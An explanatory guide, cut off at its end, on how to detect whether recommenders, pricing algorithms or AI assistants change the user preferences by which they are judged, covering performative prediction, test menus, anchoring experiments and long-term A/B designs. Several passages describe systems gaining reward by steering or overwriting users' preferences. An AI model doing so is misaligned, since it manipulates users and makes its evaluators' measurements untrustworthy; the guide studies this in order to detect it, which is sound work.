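# How to detect whether a deployed algorithm changes the preferences used to evaluate it

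## How a system can change the preferences it is judged by

Companies judge recommender systems, pricing algorithms and AI assistants by what people click, what they buy, how much they agree to pay and how they rate the system. These responses depend partly on people's preferences, which a system may alter through daily use. If it does, the company is judging the system by preferences that the system helped to shape. This is hard to detect in a given case because ordinary usage data can look the same whether or not the system changed anyone's preferences.

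Suppose a video service's recommender starts showing more crime dramas on the home screen. Some viewers who used to pick comedies try a crime drama, then a few more, and after three months they have come to like the genre. They finish more episodes and give higher ratings. Engineers retrain the recommender on this data, and it shows even more crime dramas. The company compares satisfaction before and after, finds a rise, and concludes that its recommendations have improved.

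Satisfaction may have risen because these viewers would have enjoyed crime dramas all along and the old recommender rarely offered them any. Or a hit series on a rival channel may have made detective shows popular that winter, in which case satisfaction would have risen under the old recommender too. The users themselves may also have changed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a click predictor can score better by predicting better or by changing its user base, either because individual people's interests shift or because people who dislike the content leave. Any of these explanations would produce the same rise in measured satisfaction.

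AI assistants raise the same difficulty. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a personalised assistant tries to satisfy the preferences it currently infers the user to have. If earlier conversations helped to form those preferences, satisfying them is weaker evidence that the assistant serves the user well than it seems.

### Five things that can change a purchase

A preference is how a person ranks or values a set of options. It is easy to confuse with related concepts, for example when a shopper who has bought light-roast coffee every week through a grocery app buys dark roast instead.

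When a customer of a coffee app switches from light roast to dark, her preference may have changed. If so, she will pick the dark roast even when both bags have the same price and labels. Or only her belief about the options may have changed. She still wants the freshest coffee, but a badge in the app has convinced her that the dark roast is fresher, and she switches back when she sees the roasting dates. She may instead have formed a habit, which is a tendency to repeat an action without weighing the alternatives. An old promotion got her buying dark roast for a month, and now she taps "buy again", though she would still rank the light roast first if she compared them. Or her reference price, the price she treats as normal, may have changed. The app listed dark roast at €12 for weeks, so €9 looks like a bargain to her, while a newcomer with identical tastes wouldn't buy it. Sometimes only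 her behaviour, which the purchase log records, has changed, for example because the light roast has sold out and she takes the dark instead.

The log shows one bag of dark roast in all five cases. Only the first is a preference shift, a change in how a person ranks or values the same options, described in the same way.

The way options are described can change which one people say they prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology on how preferences form, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the equivalent death rate. If a survey's wording changes between two waves, the answers can therefore shift even when people's preferences have not. The paper also separates layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values.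 These layers can conflict, as when a viewer badly wants to watch the next episode but also wants to be someone who goes to bed on time.

Their review also lists many causes of preference change that involve no algorithm. People's priorities shift as they age. Hunger alters how impatient they are, and scarcity pulls them toward immediate relief. Making a choice often leads people to value the option they picked more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. So a shift in users' preferences while a system was running is weak evidence that the system caused it. The relevant quantity is the induced shift, the part that would not have happened under a stated comparison condition. That condition is whatever users would have faced instead, such as the previous recommender or a feed with no personalisation, and the size of the induced shift depends on which one the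 investigator picks.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians use potential outcomes to represent what would have happened under a different condition. Y_i(1) is the outcome for user i with the new system, and Y_i(0) is the outcome for the same user under the comparison condition. The effect on that user is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Each user experiences only one of the two conditions, so researchers can't observe both outcomes and instead estimate average effects over groups.

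The groups have to be comparable. Say that viewers who received many crime recommendations finish 60% of the crime episodes they start, and viewers who received few finish 40%. The gap of 20 points splits into two parts:

observed gap = effect on the exposed viewers + difference that would have existed anyway

If the first group would have finished 55% without the extra recommendations, the recommendations account for 5 points of the difference. The other 15 come from confounding, which occurs when something influences both the exposure and the outcome. Here, an existing taste for crime led the recommender to pick those viewers and also raised their completion rate.

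A randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test, removes the second part. It assigns the new system at random, so people's existing tastes cannot influence who gets it, and in large groups those tastes balance out. An outside trend reaches both groups alike.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) give an example from a large Chinese short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. It did this only between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random 10% of users, and gave each of them at most one boosted clip. The paper compares 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls whose usage had been almost identical the week before. The treated group spent 2.18% more time in the app overall and 14.75% more in the small hours. The gap in the small hours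 was still 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign.

The campaign, not an outside trend, caused the extra usage. It is less clear whether the campaign changed what users like, because their feeds had changed as well. Luo and colleagues broke the number of videos played into two factors, the number recommended and the share of those that people watched. Recommendations shifted toward categories related to celebrity entertainment, which suggests that the recommender had updated on the new data. But the share watched also rose in almost every category. The recommender could have chosen better videos within each category, or viewers could have become more willing to watch. Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. They concede that they cannot fully rule out a stronger general attachment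 to the platform. Even a randomised experiment on 200,000 people therefore left the same ambiguity as the crime-drama story.

The missing property is called identification. An effect is identified if unlimited data, combined with the assumptions behind them, would determine it. The sleep experiment identifies the campaign's total effect on usage but, without further assumptions, not how much of that effect comes from changes in the users themselves. Adding another ten million users would only make the estimate of the total more precise.

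*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) has notation for something close to the missing quantity. In its model, the posts a user sees affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. U_{O_d} denotes the clicks that the usual posts would get from a user whose opinions are those that some other post, d, would have produced. Subtracting the clicks that the usual posts get from the same user without d's influence leaves only the effect of the change in the user, because the posts shown are the same in both cases. "Opinions" here includes both preferences and beliefs, so the subtraction is only a first step toward isolating a change in preferences.

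### Performative prediction

Machine learning has a general theory of models that alter their own test data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower has a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In the standard setup, a modeller looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss ℓ (a measure of error) on data Z from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that arises once people are living with model θ:

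PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ)

Performative risk (PR) is a model's average error on the data that its own deployment brings about. The model's parameters affect both its predictions and the population, so a new model can lower its error by changing either.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate the two routes. Let φ be the old model and Risk(θ, D) the error of model θ on data D. Then:

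PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first route, learning, means fitting people as they were under the old model. The bracketed term is steering, the gain or loss from changing people's behavior. Suppose the old recommender mispredicts 20% of viewing choices. The new one mispredicts 19% for viewers as they were, and 15% after it has run for three months. The company reports a gain of five percentage points. If nothing else changed over those months, one point comes from learning and four from steering.

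Accuracy checks will not reveal whether a system has changed the preferences it is judged by. The following case adapts a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, with viewers and numbers added for illustration. Without any influence from predictions, viewers whose history points toward crime drama watch a suggested episode 70% of the time. Predictions raise that rate by a fifth of the amount by which they exceed 50%. If the model predicts 70%, the viewers therefore watch 74% of the time. If it is retrained to predict 74%, they watch 74.8% of the time, and with further retraining the prediction and the rate both settle at 75%. The model is then perfectly calibrated and retraining changes nothing, yet five of those 75 percentage points come only from the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

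With the same numbers, and the mirror-image group of viewers at 30%, a model that predicts 83% has the lowest squared error, lower than the stable model's, even though only about 77% then watch. Its exaggerated prediction pushes viewers further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a related general result: accurate prediction is always achievable however predictions influence the data, but the predictions that achieve it are often undesirable.

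Two limits of the theory matter for detection. First, it considers only one cause of change, the deployed model, while real data also change for other reasons. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performative drift, which a deployed model causes, from intrinsic drift, which comes from other sources, such as the hit series on the rival channel. Both can occur at once, and standard drift detectors, which raise an alarm when data change, cannot tell them apart. Second, D(θ) always assumes that some model is deployed. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the 2020 framework therefore has no case without a deployed model and cannot define the effect of deployment itself. An investigator has to add that case for comparison.

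### Why engagement metrics cannot register the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models engagement as the match between an item and the user's preferences at that moment. Suppose a viewer values an evening of comedy at 0.8 and an evening of crime dramas at 0.3. The service shows her comedy and scores 0.8. Three months later, she values comedy at 0.4 and crime dramas at 0.9, and the service shows her crime dramas and scores 0.9. The score has risen, but the evening of crime dramas is worth only 0.3 by her earlier preferences.

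Neither number is obviously the right one, because which of her preferences should count is a question about values that can't be answered from logs. The metric has a narrower problem, which is that it doesn't account for the change from one set of preferences to the other. Extra viewing raises the system's score equally whether she is glad to have discovered crime dramas or would have been dismayed to see the change coming. Carroll and colleagues draw the extreme conclusion that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged. Star ratings have the same problem, because users give them after their preferences have changed.

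### Effect, incentive, intent

People who worry about this problem often ask whether a recommender is "trying" to change its users. This combines several questions, and researchers can answer only one of them with a detection study.

A system has an effect if it makes users' preferences differ from what they would otherwise have been. It has an incentive if causing that change would raise its score in training. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) splits this into two requirements: the system must be able to cause the change, and the change must increase its expected reward. Intent requires more than an incentive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the term only for systems that one can understand as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective, and they state that it implies nothing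 about a mind or moral status.

A system may have an incentive to change preferences but never do so, because it had too little data or capacity to learn how. At least in simulation, systems have also changed preferences without that incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared recommenders that optimise engagement over a long horizon with short-sighted ones that consider only the next choice. Only the long-horizon recommenders had a direct incentive to move people toward tastes that are easy to satisfy, but both kinds made simulated users' preferences more alike, the short-sighted ones less strongly. Krueger and colleagues built drift in user interests into their simulation, so it occurred even before they exposed the incentive by adding an outer training loop, which repeatedly replaced the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best. With the loop, the drift came earlier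 and grew larger, although the performance measure was the same.

Human intentions are no better as a guide. The platform in the sleep-reminder experiment meant to reduce late-night viewing and got more of it.

When a company says that its recommender optimises only for the next click, it is describing the system's incentives, and the effect on users still has to be measured. Measuring an effect does not establish that the system or anyone behind it was manipulating people, and users may even welcome the change.

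## Choosing a comparison and measuring preferences apart from clicks

Measuring a system's effect on preferences requires two decisions before collecting data. The first is what to use as the comparison condition, since a preference can only have shifted relative to something. The second is how to measure preferences without relying on clicks, which depend on what the system shows.

### Shifted relative to what?

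Suppose researchers show viewers of the video service a menu of half comedies and half crime dramas. New viewers pick a crime drama 30% of the time. After six months with the new recommender, they pick one 45% of the time. The table gives invented figures for how often the same viewers would have picked a crime drama under five comparison conditions.

| Comparison condition | Crime share after six months | Induced shift |
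|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences, assumed constant | 30% | 15 points |
| Previous recommender | 42% | 3 points |
| List of the most popular titles | 39% | 6 points |
| Random recommender | 33% | 12 points |
| No service at all | 36% | 9 points |

Starting preferences are the easiest baseline to obtain, because one early measurement supplies them. But using them assumes that tastes would otherwise have stayed the same for six months. If viewers would have reached 36% without the service, because of age or a hit series elsewhere, this baseline wrongly attributes those six points to the recommender too. Carroll and colleagues, who use starting preferences as one of two baselines in their simulations, call the idea "very crude". This baseline can also miss a real effect. If a recommender keeps showing cartoons to a teenager who would otherwise have outgrown them, her preferences stay the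 same and the measured shift is zero.

The previous recommender is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to launch the new one, and an ordinary A/B test provides it. But the old recommender may also have been changing users' preferences. In the table, it accounts for most of the move toward crime dramas, so the new one looks almost harmless. If a company replaces its recommender every quarter, each new one could shift preferences by one point, which is too small to notice. If those shifts add up, users will have moved ten points after ten launches, though no single test will have shown the full change.

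A list of the most popular titles, the same for every user, is an imperfect baseline for isolating what personalisation adds, because the list itself steers users toward the same hits. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) also point out in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* that personalised titles suit each user better than popular ones do, so the two groups differ in the quality of their options as well as in how the system presents them.

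A random recommender removes the system's choices altogether. Carroll and colleagues use it to approximate how preferences would develop in a person who could reach and take in all the content there is, an ideal that no one can observe. They have tried it only in simulation. With real viewers, a random menu would still reflect the catalogue, so a service that licenses three crime dramas for every comedy would still show more crime dramas. Random menus are also dull, so some viewers would leave, and those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the other group.

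The effect of the product as a whole can be measured by comparing people who have the service with people who don't. This requires a survey outside the app, because people without the app produce no clicks. Many of them will use a rival service with its own recommender, so the result is the effect of this service relative to its substitutes. Taking the app away also removes the catalogue and the hours of viewing, not just the algorithm, so not all of the nine points can be attributed to recommendations.

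None of these baselines is correct in every case, but investigators should name theirs before they see the data. Otherwise the company can pick a baseline that gives a difference of three points, and its critics can pick one that gives fifteen, using data from the same viewers.

### Test menus

Clicks mix what people like with what they are offered. The simulated users of Carroll and colleagues make this explicit. They choose according to a standard formula:

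chance of picking an item ∝ (its share of the menu) × e^(β × its value to the user)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how closely choices follow value. Suppose a viewer values comedies and crime dramas equally. From a menu with five of each, she picks a crime drama 50% of the time. If the recommender switches to eight crime dramas and two comedies, she picks one 80% of the time, even though her preferences haven't changed. Suppose she then comes to like crime dramas more, so that the exponential term for each is 1.5 times the term for a comedy. She now picks a crime drama 86% of the time on the new menu (12 against 2), but would pick one 60% of the time on the old menu. The crime drama share in her usage log rises by 36 points in total, while her change in preferences would raise it by 10 points on a balanced menu.

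Investigators can measure preferences apart from clicks with a test menu, a fixed set of options shown to every group in the same order, with the same pictures, prices and descriptions. The menu must omit predicted ratings and labels such as "recommended for you". It helps to use titles that no group has seen and to include genres that the system did not promote, so that investigators don't mistake a general rise in appetite for television for a new taste for crime shows. They must also keep the choices out of the recommender's training data, because otherwise the measurement changes what people see next.

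A test menu holds the options constant but not what people know about them. A viewer may pick the crime drama because six months of recommendations have taught her that its director is good. That changes her beliefs but not necessarily her taste. Showing every group the full trailer first narrows the gap in knowledge but doesn't close it. Test menus also miss everyone who has left the service, and departures alone can make the remaining viewers look fonder of crime dramas. Investigators therefore have to follow up with everyone they originally assigned, including those who quit.

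Surveys can reach those people. They can also cover things that no menu contains, such as whether a viewer is glad of her new habits. However, respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Wording also affects answers, so all groups need the same questions at the same time.

### Willingness to pay

Economists often prefer measures in which a false answer can leave the respondent worse off. The best known is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure (BDM), in which a person states the most she would pay for an item and a random draw then sets the price. She buys the item at that price if it is at or below her bid; otherwise, she gets nothing and pays nothing. Berry et al. (2011) describe this rule and used the procedure to sell water filters to households in rural northern Ghana.

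Suppose a song is worth €0.80 to a listener, and the price can fall anywhere between €0 and €2 with equal chance.

- She bids €0.80. If the draw is €0.55, she pays €0.55 and comes out €0.25 ahead. If it is €1.10, there is no sale.
- She bids €0.50, hoping for a bargain. At a draw of €0.55 she misses a purchase that would have left her €0.25 ahead. At a draw of €0.50 or less she pays exactly what she would have paid with an honest bid.
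- She bids €1.10. At a draw of €1.00 she has to buy, and pays €0.20 more than the song is worth to her.

Her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so her best bid is her true maximum. The incentive to bid that amount is weak, though. If she bids 30 cents too low, she loses money only when the price falls between €0.50 and €0.80. That happens 15% of the time and costs her 15 cents on average, so her expected loss is a little over two cents. In laboratory tests with an item of known cash value, most people bid something other than that value.

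Errors in people's bids matter less when the goal is to detect a shift. If listeners on the old recommender bid €0.80 on average for a song and listeners on the new one bid €0.95, an error that affects both averages equally doesn't change the 15-cent difference. Both groups need the same instructions and the same range of possible prices, since the range itself affects what people bid.

A bid also depends on things other than taste. If the song costs €0.99 in another shop, nobody should bid more than that, however much they love it. A listener who has seen high prices for weeks may bid more because her reference price has risen, an effect covered later in the price-history experiments. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) compared a plain liking scale, the same scale with incentives, and incentivised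 willingness to pay in two experiments. Both liking scales predicted choices better than willingness to pay did. So willingness to pay suits questions about spending, but a liking scale or a direct choice is probably better for questions about taste.

### Altered predictions, altered ratings

Many services show a predicted rating next to each title and later ask users for their own rating. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether the prediction influences the rating users give. They suspected anchoring, the tendency to shift a judgement toward a number just seen.

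In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched a sitcom episode and rated it on a scale of up to five stars. Before watching, some read that a recommender expected them to give it 4.5 stars, others read that it expected 1.5, and a control group saw no prediction. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 stars in the high-prediction group, 2.78 in the low-prediction group and 3.22 in the control group.

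In one variation, participants saw the number only after the episode, just before they rated it. Their averages were 3.43 and 2.88, so the timing made no detectable difference. A number that appears after the episode can't have changed how much someone enjoyed it, which makes a change in taste an unlikely explanation. In another variation, the message described the recommender as an early test version. The averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Trust in the source shouldn't matter if people were only drifting toward any number they saw, so they seem to have treated the prediction as some evidence of what their own rating should be.

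In the second experiment, the team shifted a working recommender's real predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. Participants rated a show 0.40 stars above the unaltered prediction when they had seen the raised version, and 0.12 below it when they had seen the lowered one. Ratings were almost the same whether participants saw the unaltered prediction or none. In the third experiment, which used jokes, ratings moved roughly linearly, by about 0.35 stars for every star added to or subtracted from the prediction.

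This matters to any company that scores its recommender by comparing predictions with later ratings. If users shift their ratings a third of the way toward a wrong prediction, an error of 1.5 stars looks like an error of one star. The recommender seems more accurate than it is, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

People don't pay anything to rate a song, so the effect might vanish once money is involved. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same team asked people how much they would pay for digital songs. According to the researchers' summary, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018), the three experiments involved 169 college students. In the first, the star ratings next to the songs were random, but participants believed that the system had calculated them from their past preferences. Listening to a sample was optional. The second experiment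 used real predictions with deliberate errors. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song immediately before pricing it.

The displayed stars raised willingness to pay in all three experiments. The Carlson School of Management, where Adomavicius works, puts the increase at 10–15% per star. The paper's appendix also allows a comparison with the recommender's genuine prediction for each listener. In the first experiment, one extra displayed star raised the stated price a little over half as much as one extra star in the genuine prediction. In the other two, it raised the price about a quarter as much.

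It is harder to tell what changed here than in the sitcom case. Someone who hasn't heard a song can reasonably take five stars as a sign that she will like it, so her higher price may reflect that belief. Requiring people to listen to the song should remove most of that reason, yet the stars still affected their prices. This suggests anchoring, or the researchers' explanation that people stop asking whether they like a song and start asking whether they should. A lasting change in taste remains possible, but none of the three experiments was designed to detect one. A follow-up could bring participants back a week later and have them price the same songs without stars. If the difference had disappeared, the stars would have changed only their answers, not their preferences. If it persisted, a change in taste would be a serious possibility, although participants might also be remembering the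 stars or their earlier prices.

Predicted ratings should therefore be kept off the screen whenever people state a preference. A less drastic remedy is to change how ratings are displayed, which Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) investigated in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*. Average ratings from other users need the same care. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) treats these averages as another source of anchoring and compares them with personalised predictions. A popularity list that shows star ratings is therefore a poor neutral baseline.

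### Asking people what they expect

If recommendations work partly by informing people, it makes sense to ask them what they believe before they choose. Aridor and colleagues did this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get suggestions for what to watch elsewhere.

For each user, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the list into groups of three adjacent films. They then randomly assigned the films in each group to different treatments. The site could recommend one film, could ask about another in a survey but not recommend it, and did neither with the third. The films in a group had nearly the same predicted appeal for that user, which avoids the problem with popularity lists.

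The survey showed a film's title and poster but no predicted rating. Users who hadn't seen the film said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The researchers asked again about some films after the site had a chance to recommend them. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months.

Asking users about a film draws their attention to it, and the survey-only films measure this effect. The clearest estimates come from trios in which the site surveyed or recommended at least one film. Under a strict definition of watching, users watched 1.2% of the held-back films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the films open to recommendation. If every new rating counts as a viewing, the figures are 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. Attention from the survey thus explains a tenth of the total rise under the strict definition and almost half under the broader one. Because asking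 people about an option changes what they do, every group in a preference study should answer the same number of questions.

Recommendations changed what people believed about films less than what they watched. People were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. But recommending a film had no detectable average effect on how sure they were, or on how close their expectation came to the site's prediction. An effect appeared only for films users had been very unsure about, and even at maximum uncertainty, the estimates imply that expectations moved only about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction. Aridor and colleagues consider this test conservative, because the second survey leaves out films the user has since watched, which are probably the ones where the recommendation worked best. Recommendations also led people to look for information, raising the chance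 that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while the survey alone had no such effect.

The experiment is good evidence that recommendations do more than show people a title, and some evidence that beliefs are part of the reason. It provides no evidence about whether tastes change. In the underlying theory, each film has a fixed quality for each user, which she gradually discovers, so her taste can't change. The randomisation couldn't detect a general change in taste either. If six months of suggestions had made a user fonder of crime dramas in general, she would have watched more of them in all three groups of films, and the comparison would have cancelled out the change. To detect a change in a person's taste, researchers have to randomise people, as in an ordinary A/B test, and can then add the belief survey to that test.

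*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how to collect data on users' beliefs on a running site. It notes that these beliefs distinguish two reasons for not watching a film. A user may be unsure whether the film is any good, or she may know that she dislikes films of that kind. A viewing log looks the same in both cases. If viewers on the new recommender pick more crime dramas from a test menu and have also become surer about them, learning is a likely explanation.

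An expected rating still mixes belief with preference. It can rise because a viewer thinks the film is better made than she used to, or because she now likes that kind of film. To separate the two, investigators can ask what she thinks the film is like (how violent, how well acted) and then how much she would enjoy a film that fits a given description. Only a change in her second answer, with the description held constant, is a preference shift.

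### Users who click with the next feed in mind

All measures based on behaviour inside the app assume that people click on what they want at that moment, but some people don't. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen and colleagues built a music player and varied both what they told participants about its algorithm and what participants stood to gain from steering it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in everyday life. Some said they ignore content they like because one click would bring too much of it.

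When users adjust their clicks to influence what the recommender shows them, their clicks can suggest a preference shift that didn't happen or hide one that did. A viewer who discovers that the new recommender overreacts to clicks may stop clicking on crime dramas just as she is coming to enjoy them. Test menus inside the app don't solve the problem if she assumes the system is tracking those choices too.

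Investigators can check for strategic clicking by adding a second random split, in which half of the test menus carry a truthful notice that the choice will not affect future recommendations. Suppose that without the notice, viewers on the new recommender pick crime 48% of the time and viewers on the old one 50%. With the notice, the figures are 60% and 50%. In that case, the new recommender has raised viewers' preference for crime by ten points, and strategic clicking hid the change. If the notice makes no difference in either group, strategy is probably not distorting the result, provided that viewers believed the notice, which a short question afterwards can test. If viewers don't trust the company, an outside research team can run the choice on its own website.

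### Users who read the scale differently

Ratings can be hard to interpret because viewers may change how they use the scale. After six months of well-chosen programmes, a viewer may give three stars to an episode she would once have given four. She may like it less, or she may like it just as much but have become stricter about what four stars means.

Suppose a viewer's ratings for a fixed set of clips go from 4.0 to 3.5 for comedy, from 3.0 to 2.5 for crime and from 3.5 to 3.0 for documentaries. Every rating has dropped by half a star, so the order of the genres and the gaps between them are the same. A new taste for crime would have changed those gaps. The uniform drop could mean that she now rates more strictly, or that she has tired of television altogether.

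Choices between two options can separate some of these cases because they don't use a rating scale. If she still picks comedy over crime as often as before, her ranking of the two hasn't changed, even if her star ratings have. To test whether she has tired of television, some pairs need to include an alternative to it, such as a choice between watching half an hour of an episode and receiving a small payment. If she now takes the payment more often, she probably values the episode less.

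When only ratings are practical, researchers can describe the same imaginary viewer to everyone, such as one who enjoyed an episode, finished it and doesn't want to see another, and ask how many stars that viewer's experience deserves. If the group on the new recommender gives 3.0 and the comparison group gives 3.5, their scales differ by about half a star at that point, and researchers can adjust for it. Several such descriptions, ranging from very bad experiences to very good ones, show whether the whole scale has shifted or only one end. The adjustment depends on both groups picturing the same experience, which is more likely if researchers describe plainly what the viewer did and felt than if they use words like "satisfied".

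## Testing whether past exposure has changed users

Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed without some of the rules that push down low-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, and about 0.4% more posts had appeared on their screens. After two years, they were less active. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report this experiment in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which summarizes what experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about long-run effects.

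The two-year comparison is a fair estimate of the total effect of dropping the rules, but it doesn't show that users changed. They may have grown tired of clickbait and come back less often. However, publishers may also have changed what they posted, and engineers probably changed the rest of the ranking system, so the missing rules may have mattered more at the end than at the start. In that case, someone who joined the group on the last day would also have been less active.

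The total effect on any given day has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + user learning effect

The direct effect is the immediate change in an outcome when users with no past exposure get the new system. The user learning effect is the further change that occurs because past exposure has changed users. It includes changes in tastes and habits as well as beliefs. A long A/B test measures only the sum of the two effects. If the sum falls from three points to two over three months, users may have changed, or the direct effect may have shrunk because of the season or an update elsewhere in the product.

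In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe this problem from their work on Google's search ads. The learning effects were often much smaller than the direct effects, so even a slight change in a direct effect could hide them. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead. Too many things could alter the direct effect, and a model's answer would have depended heavily on its assumptions.

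### The same system for everyone afterwards

Suppose the video service replaces a small banner for new films with a large one, and all viewers with the large banner see the same thing. A personalised system would show different things to users with different histories, which would bias the comparisons below.

The simplest design adds a stretch before and after an ordinary A/B test:

1. In the pre-period, both groups get the small banner for a week or two. Their click rates should match. If they don't, something is wrong with the random assignment or the logging.
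2. In the treatment period, one group gets the large banner for three months and the other keeps the small one.
3. In the post-period, both groups get the small banner again.

Suppose that in the post-period, viewers who had the large banner click 9.2% of the time and the others 10%. Both groups now see the same banner, so a changing direct effect of banner size can't explain the difference, and any outside trend reaches both. Apart from chance, the gap of 0.8 points must come from the three months of past exposure. Engineers normally compare two groups with identical systems, in what is called an A/A test, to find faults in their equipment. Hohnhold and colleagues noticed that after a long treatment, the difference that would normally indicate a fault is the effect they wanted to measure.

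The post-period is also a good time to show the test menus described earlier, because every group is then using the same system.

The results come only after the treatment has ended, and the treatment can last months. Users may start to change back as soon as they lose the large banner, so averaging over a long period afterward can understate the effect. The first few days can also be misleading, because the small banner is new only to the group that had the large one. Daily or weekly figures show both patterns better than a single average.

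### Treated for one day, treated throughout

*Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper from Google, introduced the cookie-cookie-day (CCD) design, which adds a second experiment to follow users while they are changing. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on later visits, and here it stands in for a user.

For the video service, the design works as follows:

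1. Engineers assign one group to the large banner for the whole three months.
2. They keep a much larger pool of viewers on the small banner.
3. Each day they draw a new random sample from this pool, show it the large banner for that day only, and then return it to the pool.
4. On each day, they compare the click rate of the viewers treated throughout with that of the viewers treated for one day.

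In the last step, both groups see the large banner on the same day, but only one group has been exposed to it over time. A switchback experiment, by contrast, moves a whole market from one system to another.

Suppose that on day 90, the click rate is 10% among viewers who have only seen the small banner, 13% among those shown the large banner for one day and 12% among those shown it throughout. The direct effect is 13 − 10 = +3 points, the user learning effect is 12 − 13 = −1 point and the total effect is 12 − 10 = +2 points. The large banner attracts more clicks, but viewers have partly learned to ignore it.

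The table repeats the calculation for two kinds of holiday season.

| Day 90 | Small banner | Large, one day | Large, throughout | Direct effect | User learning | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10% | 13% | 12% | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Holiday adds 2 points for everyone | 12% | 15% | 14% | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Holiday adds 2 points to the small banner, 4 to the large | 12% | 17% | 16% | +5 | −1 | +4 |

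A seasonal rise that is the same for everyone cancels out of all three effects, but a season that makes the large banner especially attractive changes the direct and total effects. An ordinary A/B test that began at +3 in September would then show +4 in December, and the company might conclude that viewers had come to like the banner more when they had grown tired of it. The CCD comparison still gives −1, because the season affects both groups with the large banner equally.

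That protection is limited because a season can change the learning effect itself. If viewers who have learned to ignore the banner also miss its holiday offers, their click rate might reach only 15%. The learning effect that day would then be −2 points, which is correct for December but not for the rest of the year. Seasons can also multiply click rates rather than add to them. If every rate rises by a fifth, to 12%, 15.6% and 14.4%, the learning effect becomes −1.2 points. It is still −7.7% of the one-day group's click rate, so investigators should report relative effects as well.

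### What Google and LinkedIn found

Hohnhold and colleagues used these designs to study how people's willingness to click on search ads changes with experience. They call a decline ads blindness and a rise ads sightedness. The studies usually lasted about three months. The researchers plotted daily learning effects for ten changes to Google's system, which varied the number of ads and how the system ranked them. Willingness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads people had seen. In each case it changed quickly at first and then levelled off, and exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well.

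The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test could have favoured keeping the ads, because they bring in extra revenue immediately, while users take months to learn to ignore them.

These studies are strong evidence that past exposure changed what users did, but weaker evidence that it changed their preferences, because people who have seen many useless ads may simply expect the next one to be useless too.

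LinkedIn later applied the design to ads in its news feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (2019), Yan, Tiwana and colleagues varied the minimum gap between two ads from three posts to nine, with six as the normal setting. Each fixed group had about a million members, who kept one setting in the mobile app for around three months. A separate group of about 50 million had the normal setting on all but 0.42% of visits. Its members would see the altered setting about once in 240 visits, too rarely to get used to it.

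Members who were regularly shown dense ads became less likely to click on an ad than members who saw the same density only occasionally, while those regularly shown sparse ads became more likely to click. These learning effects were much smaller than the short-term effects, although most had not levelled off after three months. The altered setting applied only in the mobile app, so members who often used LinkedIn on a computer had less exposure than their group was assigned.

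Daily users reacted strongly at the start and then stayed stable, while members who hadn't visited in the past month changed gradually and eventually caught up. The total number of likes, comments and other interactions showed no measurable learning effect, but the number of different people who interacted did, probably because less active members were still adapting. A total dominated by frequent users can therefore hide a change among less active members.

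### Using an ordinary A/B test

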